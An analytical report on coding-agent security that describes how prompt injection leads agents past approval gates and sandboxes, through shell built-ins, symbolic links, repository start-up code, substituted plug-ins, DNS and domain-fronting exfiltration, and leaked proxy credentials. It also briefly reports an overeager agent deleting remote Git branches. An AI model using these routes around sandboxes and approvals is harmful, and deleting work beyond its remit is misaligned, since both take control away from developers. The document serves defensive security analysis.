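A harness may handle the model's commands safely and still build an unsafe shell string elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes such a case, reported by the security company Pillar Security. OpenCode supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent. When a remote MCP server requires the user to log in, it supplies a web address for OpenCode to open in a browser.

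On Windows and in Windows Subsystem for Linux, a library that OpenCode used passed this address to PowerShell without quoting it properly, so PowerShell could interpret part of the address as a command. That command did not come from the model and was not checked by the command gate.

OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, but it fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September 2026. It issued no security advisory or CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners rely on, so companies running older versions may not know that they need to update. The new version fixes the flaw by using a newer release of the library, which quotes the address. It also checks that the address uses a permitted scheme, such as HTTPS. According to Pillar Security, that check could not have stopped the attack, because an address can begin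 with a permitted scheme and still contain something that PowerShell will execute. Pillar Security recommends starting the browser without a shell and passing the address as a separate argument, as in the first Python line.

### The built-ins that changed a later command

A process cannot change the working directory or environment variables of the process that started it, so a few commands have to be part of the shell itself. Examples are `cd`, which changes the shell's working directory, and `export`, which sets an environment variable for programs the shell starts later.

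*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), also written for Pillar Security, describes how these built-ins bypassed the approval system in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. The user could write an allowlist, and a Cursor service decided whether each proposed command was an executable that needed approval. The service didn't count several shell built-ins as executables, so Cursor ran them without approval even when the allowlist was empty.

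Setting a variable may seem harmless, because no other program starts. But consider these two ordinary commands:

`export PAGER=cat`

`git log`

The first command makes Git print its history all at once instead of a page at a time, which suits an agent. It does this by naming the program that Git sends its output to. An attacker could use an injected instruction to name a different program, which the approved Git command would then start. If the user had already allowed Git, they wouldn't see a prompt for either command.

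Li's notation helps to show why checking each command separately fails here. The first command changes the state from σ to σ′. The effects of the second, *s*₂, are then

Eff(*s*₂, σ′) instead of Eff(*s*₂, σ)

but the gate's verdict δ(*s*₂) is the same in both cases.

Some built-ins were dangerous even without a second command. Cursor's check did not detect when a line beginning with a built-in also wrote to a file or ran a nested command. Lisichkin used this gap to change a file that the shell reads whenever a new terminal opens, so the attack could continue after the agent stopped.

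NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes the flaw more narrowly, as built-ins that bypassed the allowlist in Cursor's automatic mode, and lists 2.3 as the first fixed version. Pillar Security reported it on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a systemic issue in September and released the fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks the user about any command its parser can't classify. Its security guidelines also discourage users from relying on allowlists.

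Lisichkin wants vendors to abandon allowlists and run everything in isolation. This case is fairly weak evidence against allowlists in general, because Cursor allowed commands it could not interpret, and a fail-closed gate would have required the user's approval. But he is right that an allow rule for Git can't account for variables set earlier.

Starting every command in a fresh shell with a fixed environment would also prevent such changes from carrying over. But developers would lose some useful features, such as activating a Python environment once and using it for the rest of the session. A fresh shell also doesn't undo changes to files, including those that shells read when they start.

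Security researchers described attacks through environment variables as early as 2020. Lisichkin notes that an attacker at the time needed a way to run several commands on the victim's machine, and that anyone with that much access usually had easier options. Prompt injection lets an outsider get the agent to run those commands.

### The name in the prompt and the file on the disk

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or directory. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens the target. Developers use links to make one copy of a file available in several places, and Git can store the links in a repository.

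A harness that checks only the name `project_settings.json` may treat the file as part of the workspace even if the name is a link to a file in the user's home directory. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, reports this mistake in six products. Wiz prepared a repository with such a link and a README with instructions for the agent to add a line to the supposed settings file. The link pointed to a file that controls who may log in to the machine or what the shell runs when it starts.

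| Product | What the user saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the change | Amazon fixed it in May |
| Augment | No prompt at all | Augment acknowledged the report but gave no further update |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0, in June |
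| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Google fixed it in May |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the change | Its developer acknowledged the report but gave no further update |

The three companies that had fixed the flaw each took about three months to do so. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

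In Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf, the user could not prevent the change. The other three asked for approval but displayed the wrong name. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a symbolic link to a settings file, but the harness built the approval prompt from the name in the workspace. Wiz classifies this as a misleading user interface, in addition to the link problem.

Anthropic argued that the scenario was outside its threat model. Users must confirm that they trust the directory before a session starts, and in Wiz's test the user had done so and then approved the edit. On this view, a user who trusts a malicious repository and approves its changes is responsible for the result.

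Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. This seems right to us, and Anthropic's own design supports it. If trusting the directory were enough to authorize every edit, Claude Code would have no reason to show a second prompt. The user decides at that prompt whether to allow a change to one particular file, so the prompt needs to identify the file that will change. Wiz overstates its support among vendors when it says that a majority chose to fix the problem, because only three of the six had done so.

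The dates in the two companies' accounts are also hard to reconcile. Wiz reported the flaw on 14 February 2026. Anthropic later told Wiz that Claude Code had included a warning about symbolic links since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February. But Wiz's table lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, a later version that should have included the warning. Perhaps the warning covered only some cases, but neither company explains the difference. According to Wiz, versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files.

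The same mistake can expose secrets when an agent reads a file. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes an attack on GitHub's hosted development environments. When a developer opened one from an issue, GitHub Copilot automatically received the issue's text as its prompt. Hidden instructions in the issue could make Copilot fetch a proposed code change that contained a link to an internal file. It would then read an access token through the link and send the token to the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

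Checking one file is not enough if the operation also touches files that go unchecked. ahacker1 reports in *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat* that a confirmation step for file edits checked only some of the paths an edit would touch, while the code that applied the edit used all of them.

To fix the symbolic-link problem, Wiz recommends that a harness resolve the link before showing the prompt, warn the user if the target is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user has agreed. Another process could still replace an ordinary directory with a link between the check and the write, while the user reads the prompt. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

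ShellPlan therefore checks again when it opens the file for an output redirection. It starts at the top of the workspace and opens one directory at a time without following links. It then checks the open file before erasing its contents. Because this check applies to the open file, changing which file the name refers to afterwards doesn't affect the result.

Li tested this with a second process that kept switching a directory between a real one and a link to a location outside the workspace. In 1,000 attempts, ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace. It wrote inside the workspace 83 times, stopped cleanly 176 times, and failed with an unhandled error the other 741 times. The method protected files outside the workspace, but the implementation was not yet fit for everyday use under those conditions.

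### Code that runs before the first prompt

A command gate checks what the model proposes, but an agent may start several programs before the model has proposed anything. When a developer opens a project, the harness typically asks whether to trust the directory and then loads the project's configuration. It may also start MCP servers and run Git to find which files have changed. All of this happens before the developer types a request.

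An attacker who controls the repository can try to influence any of this. Criminals already use this method. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, after which the editor Visual Studio Code ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious packages installed hooks in Claude Code. Hooks are commands that a harness runs automatically at certain points, such as the start of a session.

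To protect users from malicious hooks, Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and approved its exact definition, even in a trusted project. Hooks that an organization manages centrally are exempt. The review covers only the definition, so if a hook starts a script, someone can change the script without triggering another review.

Datadog looked for ways around this review in Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS. In Codex, a project's configuration could define a local MCP server, which is a program that runs on the developer's machine. Codex started the server as soon as the project opened, without the review it applies to hooks. In Claude Code, project settings could change the environment, including where the harness looked for programs. As a result, when Claude Code called Git at start-up, it ran a file from the repository instead.

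In both tests, the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic's argument about trust is stronger here than it was for symbolic links, because no later prompt gave the user false information. But the user could hardly have known what they were agreeing to. As Datadog points out, a reviewer would have to find every setting, script and program through which a project might run code, while an attacker needs only one. Datadog recommends treating trust in a project like permission to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without credentials. Datadog sells monitoring for such attacks, but this advice doesn't depend on its products.

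A decision to trust a project can also become outdated. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI tie trust to a folder, so configuration that changes after approval may load without asking the user again. A developer who trusted a project in March may run code that another contributor added in June. Mindgard recommends tying trust to the configuration's content and asking again when executable parts change. Codex already does this for hooks.

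In older versions of Claude Code, some code ran before the trust question. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* traced this to the project's Git configuration and Claude settings. Anthropic fixed both problems in version 2.0.71.

Many of these problems come from helper programs that a repository's Git configuration can name. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes research by Manifold Security on the Git commands that agents run at startup. According to grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, Manifold published eight such findings in seven agents on 1 September 2026.

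grith tested two defences against one form of the attack. A protection that Git introduced in 2022 did not stop it. Switching off the relevant setting on each Git command did, and grith reports that Claude Code now does this.

But this blocks only the setting the developers know about. In November 2026, Li found that Codex CLI 0.171.0 ran a helper from the repository's configuration at startup, although it disabled some other Git features for safety. The helper ran outside the sandbox, even though the user had marked the project as untrusted and chosen a read-only sandbox. Li reported the flaw to OpenAI on 22 November, and it was still unpatched when *ParseGap* appeared.

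Li's gate checks a repository's Git settings against a list of permitted settings and blocks Git from starting if it finds any others. It could not prevent this incident because Codex ran Git without submitting the command to the gate. Li had to change how Codex located its Git data at start-up. A developer who replaces the gate still has to check every other place where the harness starts a program.

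### Plug-ins whose pinned version nobody checked

Plug-ins add commands, hooks, MCP servers and instructions to an agent. Red Hat explains that these components inherit all of the user's permissions. A component may also call a script that contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to install the plug-in.

A marketplace can reduce the risk by reviewing one version of a plug-in and pinning it. Git gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier calculated from its content and history. If the harness installs only the commit with the pinned identifier, the plug-in's author can't change the installed code after the review.

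Researchers at the company AIR found a flaw in this process and named it Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for the pinned commit but did not verify that they had received it. Git can interpret some references in more than one way, so an attacker who controlled the plug-in's repository could supply different code while the pin still appeared correct.

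A harness can detect the substitution by asking Git which commit is now in place and comparing the answer with the pin:

`git rev-parse HEAD`

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* identifies this missing final check as the fault shared by all four products. This is the same mistake as with symbolic links, because the harness approved a name and then used whatever the name pointed to.

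An attacker would need to publish a plug-in and wait for people to adopt it, or take over the repository of an existing one. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so when the marketplace pinned a newer version, the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plug-in months before, without their doing anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed Plugin4Shell, which suggests the flaw was real. AIR's claim that it was the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is doubtful, because malicious packages had already installed hooks in Claude Code. AIR also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells a plug-in marketplace that it says was not affected.

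Claude Code has included the fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. As of 18 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. GitHub said its platform prevents the ambiguous references that the attack on Copilot depends on, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plug-ins from other hosts. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI, doesn't plan to fix it, and advises users to move to Antigravity. Until Microsoft releases a fix, Copilot users can reduce their exposure by installing plug-ins only from repositories on GitHub. Anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI would do best to remove its plug-ins.

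## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox removes some of the access that a new process would otherwise inherit from the developer. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits while the process runs.

The command `uniq names.txt unique-names.txt` looks like it only reads files, but it overwrites the second one. In a read-only sandbox, Bash and `uniq` start as usual, but when `uniq` tries to open `unique-names.txt` for writing, the kernel returns an error and the file stays unchanged. This happens however the model wrote the command and whether or not the gate parsed it correctly, because the kernel checks the request to open the file, not the command's text.

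Li's notation can express the difference. Let Eff_κ(*s*, σ) be the effects of running the string *s* under a confinement setting κ, and B_κ the effects that κ permits. If the sandbox works,

Eff_κ(*s*, σ) ⊆ B_κ for every *s* and every σ

A gate must judge each command correctly, while a sandbox needs one correct boundary. But the sandbox allows any effect inside B_κ, wanted or not. UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions pair the sandbox with the question "What can it touch?" and approval with "When must it ask?"

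*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, gives a practical reason to prefer operating-system limits to checks by the harness. A harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't control the programs that the command then launches. Operating-system limits cover those programs too, including any code that a test runner executes.

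### How an operating system confines a process

On Linux, many agents use a small program called bubblewrap, or `bwrap`, which relies on a kernel feature called namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of a resource, such as the file system or the network. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI uses bubblewrap. Bubblewrap first attaches the whole file system as read-only, then attaches the workspace on top as writable. It can also give the process a network namespace with no outside connection. Bash and every program it starts run inside this sandbox.

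Other mechanisms work at different points. *Sandbox & Security*, by sugarforever, describes where the ones that Codex uses work. The table adds containers and microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly.

| Mechanism | What it controls | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces (Linux) | Which files, processes and networks a process can see | The process still uses the host's kernel |
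| Landlock (Linux) | Which paths a process may read or change | It needs other mechanisms to cover the rest of the system |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which requests a process may make to the kernel | It can block network calls but can't judge a file by its name |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, network use and the starting of programs, according to a profile | The process still uses the host's kernel |
| Container | A separate set of files, processes and networks, built from namespaces | A kernel flaw may let code out, and any host directory attached to it is exposed |
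| MicroVM | A whole system with its own kernel | Directories and services shared from the host are still exposed |

Products combine these and change the combination over time. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI later moved to bubblewrap. In a later post, Willison notes that Anthropic uses three levels of isolation: Seatbelt or bubblewrap for Claude Code on a developer's machine, a full virtual machine for its Cowork product, and gVisor for Claude.ai. gVisor handles most of a process's kernel requests itself, so fewer reach the real kernel.

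### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

The vendors' documentation describes quite different defaults. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, and Anthropic's sandboxing guide, as of October 2026. Except in the first row, the Claude Code column describes what happens once the user has turned the sandbox on.

| | Codex CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
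| On by default | Yes | No |
| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Windows | A native Windows sandbox | Only inside WSL2, Windows' Linux environment |
| Writing | The workspace and temporary directories | The working directory and a temporary directory |
| Reading | Most files on the computer | All files except those the user or the product denies |
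| Network | Off | Through a proxy, which asks about each new domain |
| Protected inside the workspace | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Agent settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks and Git configuration |

Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, unless the user has set it to exit instead. A team that relies on the sandbox should use that setting.

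In both products, a sandboxed command can read far more than it can write. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration, although OpenAI described reading as configurable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that limit both reading and writing, but Codex ignores the chosen profile if any active configuration file still contains the older sandbox setting.

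Limiting network access matters more when commands can read files freely. A malicious test could read the developer's private keys during `npm test`, but with the network off, it couldn't send them anywhere directly. Anthropic therefore treats file and network isolation as parts of one protection. Without network isolation, hijacked code could upload whatever it had read, and without file isolation, it could alter the machine to regain network access.

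Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, as does the start-up code discussed in the previous section. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program.

### When an allow rule removes the sandbox

Li tested the read-only sandbox of Codex CLI 0.171.0 with no allow rules. None of the 55 commands that misuse inspection programs made a lasting change to the files Li monitored. With rules allowing ordinary inspection programs, Codex's gate allowed 39 of the 55 commands. Codex runs a command with no sandbox when every part of it matches an allow rule.

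| Test set | Lasting changes in the read-only sandbox | Commands allowed to run without it once allow rules matched |
|---|---|---|
| Misused inspection programs | 0 of 55 | 39 of 55 |
| Replayed attacks from advisories | 0 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Changes to workspace files and Git metadata | 0 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Adversarial commands | Not measured | 20 of 968 |

The first column comes from running the commands in the sandbox, and counts changed files but not programs started. The second comes from the gate's verdicts, from which Li inferred that the sandbox would be missing. Li checked the inference in live sessions with five commands and two models. Codex never started bubblewrap in the ten trials, and the prohibited effect occurred in every one. In one case, `sed` launched a program that the user's rules explicitly forbade.

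The cause is a single decision that controls two things. In the formula for a gate, κ(*s*) is the confinement the gate selects for a command. In Codex it works out as

κ(*s*) = no sandbox, if allow rules match every command in *s*

κ(*s*) = the sandbox the user chose, otherwise

So a mistaken "allow" also removes the protection that would have contained the mistake. Li calls this a confinement divergence, in which a command causes a prohibited effect that the user's own sandbox setting would have prevented.

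OpenAI's *Rules* introduces rules as a way to control which commands run outside the sandbox, and defines "allow" as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting". The page's example is a GitHub command that displays a pull request. The command needs the network, so it can't work in the default sandbox, and the purpose of the rule is to let it run outside.

`uniq` doesn't need to leave the sandbox. A developer who allows it probably wants fewer prompts, and OpenAI's page encourages this reading by describing the allow list as a way to skip the prompt on future runs. The documentation shows that Codex behaves as intended, but the design is still poor, because someone who starts Codex with a read-only sandbox has clearly asked for nothing to be written. A separate setting for leaving the sandbox would work just as well for the GitHub command.

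Li reported the problem to OpenAI on 22 November 2026, and OpenAI had not patched it when *ParseGap* appeared. For now, a Codex user should assume that every allow rule also exempts matching commands from the sandbox. In the default mode, Codex already runs commands inside the workspace automatically, so a rule for a program like `uniq` adds little.

Claude Code has a milder form of the same coupling. It has a separate list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and an allow rule alone doesn't add a command to it. But if a command fails in the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside, and a matching allow rule approves this retry without a prompt. An allow rule therefore leaves a harmless command sandboxed if it works the first time, but this protects less if an injected instruction can get the model to request the retry. Users can add a rule that requires a prompt for every such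 retry, or turn these retries off.

### Damage inside the workspace, and afterwards

Most coding tasks require changes to files, so developers usually choose a sandbox with a writable workspace. Li tested this mode in Codex too. The sandbox protected all eight targets in Git's metadata and permitted all 20 ordinary file changes, as its policy specifies. None of the 968 adversarial commands changed the monitored files outside the workspace.

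The sandbox leaves the project itself exposed. In Li's live sessions, both models overwrote a source file, edited the project's package settings and deleted a source directory, all of which the sandbox allowed. Codex also has a classifier for dangerous commands, but it rated 27 of the 28 workspace commands as safe. The Git metadata is read-only, so the developer can recover anything already committed, but uncommitted work may be lost.

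That protection also blocks `git commit`, which writes to Git's metadata and so has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration in the `.git` directory, the parts that can make Git start another program, so the agent can commit from inside the sandbox.

Files written in a sandbox can also do harm after the agent has finished. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported sandbox escapes in four coding agents that worked because tools outside the sandbox treated files written inside it as safe. The same problem arises when an agent edits a project's build script and the developer then builds the project in an ordinary terminal, where the script runs with all of the developer's access.

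Claude Code's list of protected files addresses part of this problem. If a confined command could edit the agent's settings, it could add a hook, which the harness would later run outside the sandbox. In an earlier version, a command could escape the bubblewrap sandbox, but only if the `.claude` directory was writable. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and notes that version 2.1.2 fixed it. The current sandbox stops commands from creating missing settings files as well as from changing existing ones. On Linux, it prevents their creation by putting an empty read-only file where each missing file would be while a command runs.

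A list of files the agent is blocked from editing can't include the build script, because editing build scripts is part of an agent's job. The developer therefore has to review the agent's changes before running the script, or run the script in a sandbox too.

A stronger boundary doesn't remove this problem either. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, shares the workspace with the host by default, so any changes the agent makes to Git hooks and build files appear on the host immediately. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese report on a Docker post from August 2026, notes that a changed hook doesn't appear in `git diff`, where a developer would normally look. Docker offers an option that gives the agent its own copy of the project. The developer then has to bring the finished work back, which at least gives them a chance to review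 it.

Sharing directories also depends on the sandbox applying its own settings correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that left a host directory writable from inside the sandbox although the user had attached it as read-only. *Docker Sandboxes* from stack.watch lists a flaw from November 2026 in which the tool for copying files between host and sandbox could follow a link made inside the sandbox to a host file outside the workspace.

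### Ways out through the network

An agent with no network access can't install packages or fetch documentation, so many users permit a list of domains. Anthropic's proxy checks the requested hostname against this list, but a permitted host may still accept data from anyone. If the list includes `github.com`, for example, hijacked code could upload the project to a repository the attacker controls.

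By default, the proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't look inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to reach an unlisted site through domain fronting, in which a connection names one site outside the encryption and requests another inside it, hosted by the same provider. The proxy and the provider then act on different names, much as a gate and a shell can read one command differently.

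Lookups in the domain name system (DNS) can also carry data out, as in the old flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands. Two sandbox products overlooked or accepted this:

- Docker Sandboxes applied its list of permitted destinations to web traffic but not to DNS queries. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), its DNS server forwarded any name without consulting the policy. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), lists versions before 0.33.0 as affected.
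- Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service that runs code for agents, allowed DNS queries in a mode described as having no network access. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used the queries and their answers to send commands in and get results out. Amazon considered this intended behaviour and told customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode.

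Amazon's answer is hard to accept, because a customer who chooses a setting described as "no network access" has no reason to look for a network channel.

### Credentials that code can use without seeing them

The simplest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version supplies secrets while it sets up a project and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to hide, so a sandboxed command can read any credential file or environment variable that the user hasn't listed.

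Agents often need to log in to services. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the real credential, and Claude Code offers this as an option. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when the command sends a request to an approved host. Malicious code that prints or uploads its environment reveals only the placeholder.

Docker Sandboxes also keeps real keys on the host, but CVE-2026-136998 shows how this method can fail. A developer could install a third-party kit, a package that configures an agent, and approve the domains to which Docker might send a key. According to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from IT之家, Docker recorded those domains but on later runs checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. If an update to the kit changed the destination to an attacker's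 server, the proxy sent the real key there without new approval. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection, with no record that a key was sent.

The microVM's isolation was never broken and the key never entered the sandbox, but the key could still leak. This contradicts Anthropic's argument, which Willison quotes, that credentials can't leak if they never enter the sandbox. Whatever holds the key has to check the destination each time it sends the key.

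The flaw affected 13 services. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* says that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key. It reports no confirmation of widespread misuse. Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. This version enforces the approved destinations and treats a credential with no approved destination as missing. Users of the affected versions should also replace any keys that a kit might have exposed.

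The hosting company Daytona (2026) reported that its proxy had mistakenly passed an account credential into customers' sandboxes along with incoming requests. Code inside a sandbox could use that credential to reach the customer's other sandboxes. Daytona fixed this in under five hours by removing the credential at the proxy.

Code in a sandbox can misuse even a correctly protected key while the agent runs. Docker Sandboxes lets this code sign in with the developer's SSH key by sending a request to the host, so that commands such as `git push` work. The code can't copy the key, but it can act as the developer on any server that the network rules allow, which @IT describes as borrowing the key.

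### NVIDIA's three required controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents. Each answers a kind of attack that the team has seen work:

| Required control | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | An attacker uploads source code and keys, or controls the machine remotely |
| Block writing outside the workspace | An attacker changes a file that a shell runs at start-up, or replaces a common program, and so gets out of the sandbox or returns later |
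| Block all changes to agent configuration, wherever it is | An attacker adds a hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox, perhaps for everyone who clones the project |

NVIDIA's guidance is based on the team's experience and includes no measurements, but the cases above fit it well. Codex's default sandbox largely meets the first two requirements. Claude Code can meet them if the user turns on its sandbox and keeps the list of domains short.

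The third is harder to meet in full. NVIDIA includes instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which shape what the model does in later sessions, and wants only the user to be able to edit them, by hand. Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`. Many developers also ask the agent to maintain its own instructions, which a complete ban would prevent.

NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, confining the whole editor along with its hooks and MCP servers, using a separate kernel, keeping secrets away from the agent, and clearing out old sandboxes. It wants a person to approve any action that breaks the isolation, every time it occurs, but human approval proved unreliable in Anthropic's experiment. NVIDIA knows about this problem and intends such approvals to be rare. How rare they are depends on how often ordinary work runs into the sandbox's limits.

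### Can isolation replace command rules?

Pillar Security calls for replacing command allowlists with isolation. NVIDIA gives this some support, as it expects operating-system limits to make blocks on particular commands redundant unless the sandbox is misconfigured.

The evidence supports this view for damage to the developer's own machine. Codex's gate allowed most of the misused inspection programs, but its read-only sandbox prevented them from making any lasting file changes. Docker says the Cursor attack with environment variables would still run inside a microVM, but the developer's home directory and key files wouldn't be there to steal. Docker sells the product, however, and is explaining its design rather than reporting an independent test.

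Isolation also blocks a lot of legitimate work, as the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues showed. Anthropic's guide lists everyday tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, most database drivers and plain SSH. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't directly reach a development server running on the same machine. Users get around these failures by exempting commands from the sandbox, which gives those commands the user's full access. Anthropic points out that if `docker compose` is exempted, the agent can edit the file that specifies what Docker runs, then run `docker compose` outside the sandbox.

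A usable sandbox still needs allowlists of directories, hosts and exempted commands. Directory lists are more reliable than command lists because the kernel checks each attempt to open a file. Host lists are less reliable, as domain fronting and the DNS flaws show. Docker warns that a network that is closed by default but has many exceptions is more open than it looks.

Some harmful actions also need only the access that a sandbox has to allow. One of the overeager agents in Anthropic's incident log deleted remote Git branches. Deleting a branch and publishing a finished change can use the same program, host and login, so a sandbox that permits one will usually permit the other. A rule about the command can distinguish them. Claude Code keeps such rules active even when it runs sandboxed commands without asking, so a developer can still require a prompt for every `git push`.

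That rule would probably have caught the overeager agent, but an attacker might get around it by wording the command differently. The server can protect the branch more dependably, either by rejecting the deletion or by giving the agent a login without permission to delete it.

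## How does conventional application security treat the same problem?

Web applications ran commands containing text from outsiders long before coding agents existed. Security researchers developed a standard account of what goes wrong and advice on how to prevent it. In both, they assume that a programmer wrote the command and an outsider supplied only part of it, which isn't true of an agent.

### A filename that reaches a shell

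Suppose a company's website has a form in which visitors type the name of a report to see its size and date. The server is written in Python and runs this line:

`subprocess.run("ls -l " + filename, shell=True)`

If a visitor enters the report name `sales-2025`, the shell runs the `ls` command that the programmer intended. But the visitor can also enter characters that end one command and begin another. The shell then runs `ls`, followed by a program of the visitor's choice, with all of the web server's access. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this OS command injection. It occurs when software builds a command from outside input without neutralizing special elements that could change the command. The shell works correctly. *Command Injections*, a chapter on the University of Wisconsin's website, explains that the attack is on the command line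 that the application builds.

Accepting only filenames made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens keeps out the characters that separate commands, but it still allows argument injection (CWE-88). In MITRE's example, which uses almost the same program, a name that begins with a hyphen passes the check and `ls` treats it as an option. The visitor can then list every subdirectory, even though no second command runs.

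MITRE suggests three ways to close this gap. The programmer can stop using `ls`, put a pair of hyphens in front of the filename, or require the name to start with a letter or digit. (MITRE's corrected pattern also rejects names with only one character. This is a typical mistake for a positive rule, and a user will probably report it before long.)

A safer version of the line passes each argument separately:

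`subprocess.run(["ls", "-l", "--", filename])`

No shell parses the filename now, so a separator in it is just another character. The server still has to check the name, or a visitor could ask about files in other directories. Python can also read a file's size and date with `os.stat(filename)`, without starting another program.

### The standard advice

The *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends avoiding operating-system commands wherever a library function can do the job. If a program must run a command, it should pass the arguments separately from the command and validate all outside input. The command must be on a list of allowed commands, and the arguments must match explicit rules. The application should also run with the lowest privileges it needs, if possible under an account used only for a single task.

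*5.3.8 The application protects against OS command injection*, a requirement at all three levels of OWASP's verification standard, calls for separate arguments or proper escaping.

Positive rules work well when the programmer knows what a value should look like. The cheat sheet's example accepts three to ten lowercase letters and digits, which would suit a product code. If a developer applied the same rule to an agent's whole command, it would reject `git log` because of the space and `ls` because it is too short, but it would accept `reboot`. The rule can keep a value from turning into code, but it doesn't establish whether code is safe to run.

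MITRE rates the effectiveness of sandboxes against command injection as limited, because they reduce the damage without removing the fault. Trail of Bits calls sandboxing the most effective defence available for agents. Both positions are reasonable, because the programmer of the web form can remove the fault completely and needs a sandbox only as a backup. An agent has to run commands to be useful, so its security depends much more on the sandbox.

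### Defining an attack by its syntax

To say exactly which inputs are attacks, Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, modelled a web application as a function that joins constant strings and user inputs. The result is a query *q*, usually for a database:

*q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ

Each part of the command is either a constant the programmer wrote or an input that has passed through a filter. In the web form, `ls -l ` is the constant and the filename is the input.

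Under their definition, *q* is an attack if both of these conditions hold:

1. *q* has a valid syntax tree.
2. For at least one input, no node of a permitted kind in the tree covers exactly that input's text.

A separate policy, *U*, lists the permitted kinds of node. The name `sales-2025` fills one node, a single word, so it is harmless. An input that contains a separator covers the end of one command and all of another. No single node covers exactly that text, so the input has changed the structure the programmer intended.

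A tool can apply the definition mechanically instead of guessing which characters are dangerous. Su and Wassermann built SQLCheck, a tool that puts markers around each input, follows them into the finished query and parses the result. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two languages. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries, taking about three milliseconds per query. Su and Wassermann note that nobody had written the attacks specifically to defeat SQLCheck.

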